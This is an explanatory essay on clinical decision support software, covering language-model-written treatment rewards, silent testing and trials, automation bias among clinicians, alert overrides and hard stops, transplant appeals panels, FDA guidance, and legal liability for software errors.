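### A reward written by a language model

In *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026), the language model had a larger role. It chose which measurements mattered for a disease, and clinicians checked its choices and reasons. It then wrote several possible reward functions as code. This avoided copying doctors' decisions, but the reward depended on what the language model had learned about medicine.

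In outline, each reward had this form:

```
reward = health after treatment − health before treatment
         − cost of the treatment's intensity
```

The health score rises as measurements approach normal, and old measurements count for less. Rewarding the change in this score removes an incentive to prolong intensive care. If software earned 10 points for every hour in which a patient was stable, it could collect 240 points a day by keeping the patient stable in intensive care. With a reward for change, an improvement from 4 to 10 earns 6 points once. The researchers also made the health score shrink over time to discourage long stays, which again raises the question of how many days in hospital a small gain in safety is worth. Intensive treatment carries a penalty, which a large enough improvement can outweigh.

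Xu and colleagues chose among the candidate rewards by checking how well each matched patients' outcomes, how much it relied on recent data and whether it favoured efficient treatment. They then trained policies for sepsis (7,501 patients), ventilator settings (2,168) and dialysis (857), and estimated each policy's value from old records. Higher values, closer to zero, are better.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
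|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on changes in the patient's condition | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Trained on the new reward | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

The new reward did best in this comparison, but its lead was small for sepsis and negligible for dialysis, where the 95% interval ran from −52.7 to −16.5. The comparison scored every policy with the same separate reward, written by a different language model, DeepSeek-R1. If both models' rewards contained the same mistake about good care, the policy trained on the new reward would score well because of that mistake.

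Xu and colleagues concluded that survival works better as a check on a reward than as the reward itself, because a strong patient can survive poor treatment and a very sick one can die despite good treatment. They also argued that software should be judged only on deaths in intensive care, since it has no control over what happens after discharge. The AI Clinician's developers had used 90-day survival because short-term improvements can mislead. Neither study shows which choice would save more patients.

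Both new rewards matched outcomes reasonably well under the care doctors had given, but cost also tracked health in the insulin simulator until software began to optimise cost. Checking for a correlation in old records can therefore help developers reject a bad reward, but it can't show that a reward is safe to maximise. Zhao adds that learning a reward from preferences or language still involves a choice of values. Developers still need to be able to trace each part of the reward to something that patients, doctors or managers said they wanted.

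### Silent running, then a trial

Developers can do all these checks before the system is used on new patients. Next, a hospital can run it silently, so that it produces scores or recommendations for current patients but nobody treating them sees the output. Mass General Brigham tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way.

Silent running can reveal problems that tests on old records miss. Suppose a database lists each blood test under the time a nurse took the sample, but the result reaches the ward two hours later. A model tested on the database receives the result two hours earlier than it would on the ward, so its warnings come later in practice than they did in the test. During silent running, staff can also count how many patients the system would flag, repeat the comparisons between groups and ask clinicians to review cases where they disagree with it.

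Because nobody acts on the output, silent running can't show whether acting on it would help, how staff would respond, or how their responses would change later data. The pneumonia model's predictions would have been accurate in a silent test, since patients with asthma would still have gone to intensive care.

A trial can answer these questions by randomly assigning patients, clinicians or hospitals to care with or without the system. Its main outcome should matter to patients and differ from the training target. A trial of the liver score that measured only survival over the next five years would repeat the limit that put younger patients at a disadvantage. A trial of a care-management model should count medical crises as well as spending. For a sepsis policy, researchers could record whether survivors were living at home a year later.

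Such trials have to be large. If 16% of patients die under usual care and a treatment policy would reduce this to 14%, researchers would need about 5,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would need more if they randomised whole hospitals. A trial that measured days without organ support instead would often need fewer patients and give an answer sooner, but researchers would then have to show that more of those days lead to longer or better lives.

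## Does leaving the final decision to a clinician solve the problem?

Even if a trial shows that a system helps patients on average, the next patient may be an exception. Hospitals therefore use most decision support as advice and leave the final decision to a doctor or nurse.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis alert for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The alert prompted the charge nurse to tell Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. But Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, and he feared the extra fluid would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

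The argument for human review is that clinicians can make exceptions like this for any patient. Hart made his because he knew what the fluids were supposed to achieve and could see that they might do harm, so nobody had to think of the exception in advance.

But Hart had to notice the catheter, have time to examine the woman before treatment began, and be free to refuse. He barely had that freedom. The dispute ended only because a doctor happened to be within earshot. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that human review depends on people checking AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

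### Do clinicians notice wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. A clinician may follow bad advice, or may fail to act because the system gave no advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

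Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The errors were in three of the six cases, so if they didn't lower scores on the other three, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

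Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A real product might make fewer mistakes, but rarer mistakes could be harder to notice.

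Warning clinicians that a recommendation may be wrong can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, along with a traffic light for each recommendation based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. But the method works only if the other models detect the mistake, and they are probably better at detecting errors that a researcher has planted than errors they would make themselves.

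Clinicians can make the same mistakes as a model. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors carry out 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the suggestions, compared with 62.3% when they could not. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestions and 38.8% of the time if they could not.

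The gap between the last two figures suggests automation bias, but it was not statistically significant. The 38.8% shows a separate limit on human review, since a doctor who would have made the same mistake alone can't be expected to correct it, even with careful checking. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the research team had a link to the company that makes the assistant.

One study of real care is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether specialists' notes differed when a chatbot had interviewed the patient beforehand. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and they showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but the comparison did not test whether they would have caught a serious error.

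### Errors that a reviewer never sees

A clinician can reject a bad recommendation only if the system shows one. When the amiodarone alert stopped firing at Brigham and Women's, doctors had nothing to override. They could still have ordered the thyroid test themselves, but the hospital had installed the alert because doctors sometimes forget to order it.

Other errors are visible only across many patients. A doctor reviewing one candidate for a care-management programme may see a reasonable score and cannot know that equally scored patients of another race are sicker. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the doctors who made the final choice corrected very little of the bias. A surgeon can decline a liver for the patient whom the UK's score ranks first, but nobody can tell from that decision whether the score has ranked younger patients too low.

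Human review therefore works best for exceptions like Hart's patient, where the decisive fact is in front of the clinician. Detecting a wrong target variable requires comparing groups of patients, which is not part of a bedside decision.

### Time and information

Clinicians often have information that the software lacks. Ziad Obermeyer told Scientific American that models miss important details, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. But clinicians may know too little about the software to judge when to disagree with its output.

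In 2023 UC Davis Health, a California hospital system, tried a chest sensor called BioButton on a cancer ward. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, said its alerts reported changes in vital signs without enough detail to act on. Managers had told nurses it could help detect bleeding in the brain, but Beebe pointed out that slurred speech or difficulty waking usually comes before changes in heart rate and temperature. The hospital dropped the device after about a year, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

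Checking also takes time from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at another Californian hospital, estimated that about half of the alerts from its central monitoring team were false. Staff have to assess every one, even when that means leaving patients they already know are at high risk. In the Spanish simulation, consultations with the AI assistant took 10.7% longer.

Limited interpretability was a common complaint in *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), a review of 13 studies of systems in use. Showing an explanation beside the recommendation could address that complaint, but the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when a recommendation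 is harder to check. An explanation is therefore most useful when it gives the clinician something to verify, such as the blood result that triggered the alert.

### How often do clinicians override alerts?

Clinicians often override ordinary alerts, although automation bias might suggest that they would follow whatever appears on the screen. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a January 2026 article, reports that override rates for drug alerts can exceed 90%. It warns that repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss the alerts that matter.

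How often doctors override warnings depends heavily on the alert and the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings shown to doctors about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. Emergency doctors overrode 4% and rheumatologists 57%. Patients' earlier use of such painkillers may partly explain the overrides. Doctors overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken them before and about 4% for the others, perhaps because earlier use without trouble seemed reassuring.

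A doctor who overrides an alert may also be postponing a decision rather than rejecting the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243 (59.6%). In 650 of those overrides, the doctor planned to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible steps before changing a prescription, but the figures don't show how many doctors took them.

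Judging whether an override was justified requires examining the patient's records. Becker's Hospital Review's *The Most Commonly Overridden CDS Alarms* summarises an older study of 157,483 alerts, of which clinicians overrode 52.6%. Reviewers checked 600 overrides and judged 53% appropriate. The share judged appropriate ranged from 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function to 92% for allergy warnings, although clinicians had overridden both kinds of alert at almost the same rate, about 78%.

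The override rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the rule or the clinician is at fault. If 92% of allergy overrides are appropriate, the hospital should fix the allergy rule. If only 12% of kidney overrides are appropriate, many patients are probably receiving unsuitable doses even though a clinician nominally makes the final decision. The problem also occurs outside alerts, since doctors' departures from the CHADS2 guideline did no better than chance at preventing strokes.

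### Hard stops

If a hospital thinks clinicians dismiss too many good alerts, it can replace a soft alert, which clinicians can click past, with a hard stop, which blocks the order.

In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of this approach at two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens the effect of warfarin, so taking them together can cause serious bleeding. The investigators assigned 1,981 clinicians to a control group or to an alert that they called nearly a hard stop because it made ordering both drugs so difficult. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

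Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. But the investigators ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses, so the hard stop added about 85. Comparing those 85 with the four delays overstates the benefit, because most of the 85 patients would not have bled anyway, and doctors can often manage the combination by monitoring the blood more closely. The trial did not measure whether the hard stop prevented more harm than it caused.

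An exception route can reduce the delays. In an invented example, an alert appears 1,000 times a year. The doctor should change the order in 900 cases, and in the other 100 the patient needs both drugs. If the alert is soft, doctors dismiss it 80% of the time, whether or not it is right. If there is an exception route, they ask a pharmacist every time, and the pharmacist approves 90% of the justified requests and 10% of the unjustified ones.

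| | Unsuitable orders that go through | Needed orders that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Soft alert | 720 | 20 |
| Hard stop without exceptions | 0 | 100 |
| Hard stop with an exception route | 90 | 10 |

The exception route does better than the soft alert in both columns, but 90 patients who need the drugs have to wait for approval. The wait hardly matters if a pharmacist answers within minutes, but a patient with a severe infection could get much worse if nobody answers until morning. The pharmacist also needs a reason to look beyond the alert, because one who only reapplies the same rule will refuse the same patients.

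Hard stops therefore suit orders that are almost never right, and only if somebody can approve exceptions at any hour. Severe drug allergies are a plausible candidate. *Preventing Overrides of Severe Drug Allergy Alerts Initiative* (Abu Esba, Al Moaiseib and colleagues, 2024) describes a system upgrade for that purpose in Saudi Arabia.

### Appeals panels

When a decision can wait for hours or days, a hospital can refer an exception to people outside the team that wants it. Liver transplantation has two well-developed systems of this kind.

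The UK set up its National Appeals Panel in 2011 for patients who fall outside the standard criteria for joining the transplant list. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote, except the one making the appeal. An ordinary appeal succeeds if at least four centres support it, normally within five working days. For patients who may die within days, the centres must reply within 12 hours.

From 2011 to 2020 the panel received 149 appeals and approved 128 (86%). Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and 90% of those were alive five years later, compared with about 83% of ordinary adult recipients. This suggests that the standard criteria would have excluded many people who could benefit. The comparison is somewhat biased in the panel's favour, because centres choose which patients to put forward and the recipients were fairly young (median age 39).

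However, the panel decides only who may join the list. It does not change a patient's position, so a young adult whom the Transplant Benefit Score ranks too low gains nothing from an appeal.

In the United States, doctors can challenge the ranking. If a transplant programme believes that a patient's severity score understates the urgency, it can ask the National Liver Review Board for a different score, called an exception score. The board's members are liver transplant doctors and surgeons from across the country. The national transplant network (OPTN)'s *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* proposes guidance that would give patients who have had immunotherapy for liver cancer a way to obtain an exception score. It also clarifies that patients whose cancer returns after surgery do not have to wait six months for a full exception score.

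Proposals like these turn exceptions that doctors have argued for into written guidance. This makes later decisions more consistent, but the guidance is itself a specification and will have its own gaps. Appeals also depend on someone noticing a problem and having the time to argue the case. The few appeals over care hours that succeeded in Arkansas mostly did so on procedural grounds. In the two liver systems, doctors judge whether the rule suits the patient, which is more useful than checking whether officials followed it.

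### How US regulation relies on human review

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates decision support software depends partly on human review, because software is exempt only if it lets health professionals review the basis for its recommendations. Software that directly advises patients or their carers does not qualify for the exemption.

FDA issued its current guidance on the subject in January 2026. To meet the condition, it recommends that developers:

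- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- list the information it needs and the required quality;
- describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
- show the user anything missing or unexpected in the patient's own data.

This list does not explicitly include the target variable, although a good description of the testing would include it. A doctor could review every input to a "risk" score, including diagnoses and past bills, and still misunderstand the result if they didn't know that the score predicted cost.

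The FDA's guidance treats urgent decisions differently because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA adds that automation bias increases when action is urgent. For example, the FDA does not intend to actively regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test. It would oversee the same software as a device if the software predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

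*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical. The FDA also now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This avoids forcing developers to add pointless alternatives, but it also removes options that might prompt a doctor to think again.

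The larger weakness is that the exemption depends on what the software enables clinicians to do, not on what they do. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of more than 12 minutes per case, access to other sources and training in AI, and many still accepted wrong advice. A developer could follow all of the FDA's recommendations without showing that clinicians catch errors. According to the guidance, some developers may need to test usability. Including a few wrong recommendations in such a test would be a direct way to check whether clinicians catch them.

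Rules for generative AI are still developing. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency planned to draft guidance on generative AI over the following year.

### Who is legally responsible?

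If regulators expect clinicians to catch a system's mistakes, courts may hold clinicians responsible when they don't. Prictor (2022) examined this under Australian law in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, using a scenario adapted from an American case report.

A drug database has separate lists for alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs that act as both. An engineer writing an alert assumes the beta-blocker list includes the combined drugs, but it doesn't. A patient who has had a heart attack is already taking one of these combined drugs. The software finds no beta-blocker on his record and recommends starting one. A doctor prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose three days later.

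Prictor concludes that the patient's family would probably win a negligence claim against the doctor, who could have checked the medication record. Relying on the software would be a weak defence, because its purpose is to support a doctor's judgement. A negligence claim against the developer would be harder, because the doctor was an intermediary between the software and the patient. The family might do better under consumer law, which makes manufacturers liable for goods with safety defects.

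A clinician who makes the final decision carries much of the legal risk for a mistake that the engineer made and could have found with one test patient. Prictor notes that clinicians must be on guard against a system meant to help them. If they check everything from scratch, the software saves little time.

The law may also influence how developers design alerts. Prictor argues that a court would be more likely to find that the developer owed the patient a duty of care if the software forced doctors to follow its advice. A developer worried about lawsuits could therefore prefer an alert that doctors can dismiss, even where a hard stop with a quick exception route would be safer. The analysis applies to one country, so courts elsewhere may divide responsibility differently, and it predates most clinical use of language models.

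### When a doctor and the software disagree

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss three proposals for settling disagreements between a doctor and the software: the doctor defers to the software, overrules it or asks another doctor. They argue that none works as a general policy, because disagreements have different causes.

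Their example is a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung, a history of bleeding from the gut and chronic kidney disease. Hypothetical software, which performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of an anticoagulant. An experienced doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The patient is stable and, after bad experiences with such drugs, worries about bleeding. Medical guidelines do not settle the question, because the evidence on small clots is mixed.

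Supporters of deferring to software argue that, when trained on many cases, it may draw on more knowledge than one doctor has. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay from August 2026, goes further. According to Medical Economics, it argues that when AI consistently outperforms people, it also tends to perform better alone than with a person supervising it. In 1984, Leli and Filskov found the same pattern with clinicians and a statistical rule.

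This is a serious objection to human review, especially for well-defined diagnoses where doctors' changes mostly add errors. But some of the essay's evidence comes from simulated examinations, in which the examiners have already decided what counts as a correct answer. A system's greater accuracy is a reason to defer to it only if it is predicting the right thing and has the facts that matter for the patient.

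The cause of the disagreement over the lung clot therefore matters more than whether the doctor or the software is usually right. If the software lacks the patient's history of bleeding, the doctor has good grounds to overrule it. If both have the same facts and the doctor just has a feeling that this patient is different, the evidence on doctors who depart from formulas favours the software. A second doctor could help by checking the scan or the estimate of bleeding risk. But if the two recommendations differ because one gives more weight to avoiding a bleed and the other to treating the clot, someone has to ask the patient which they would prefer, because neither the software nor a second doctor can settle that for them.
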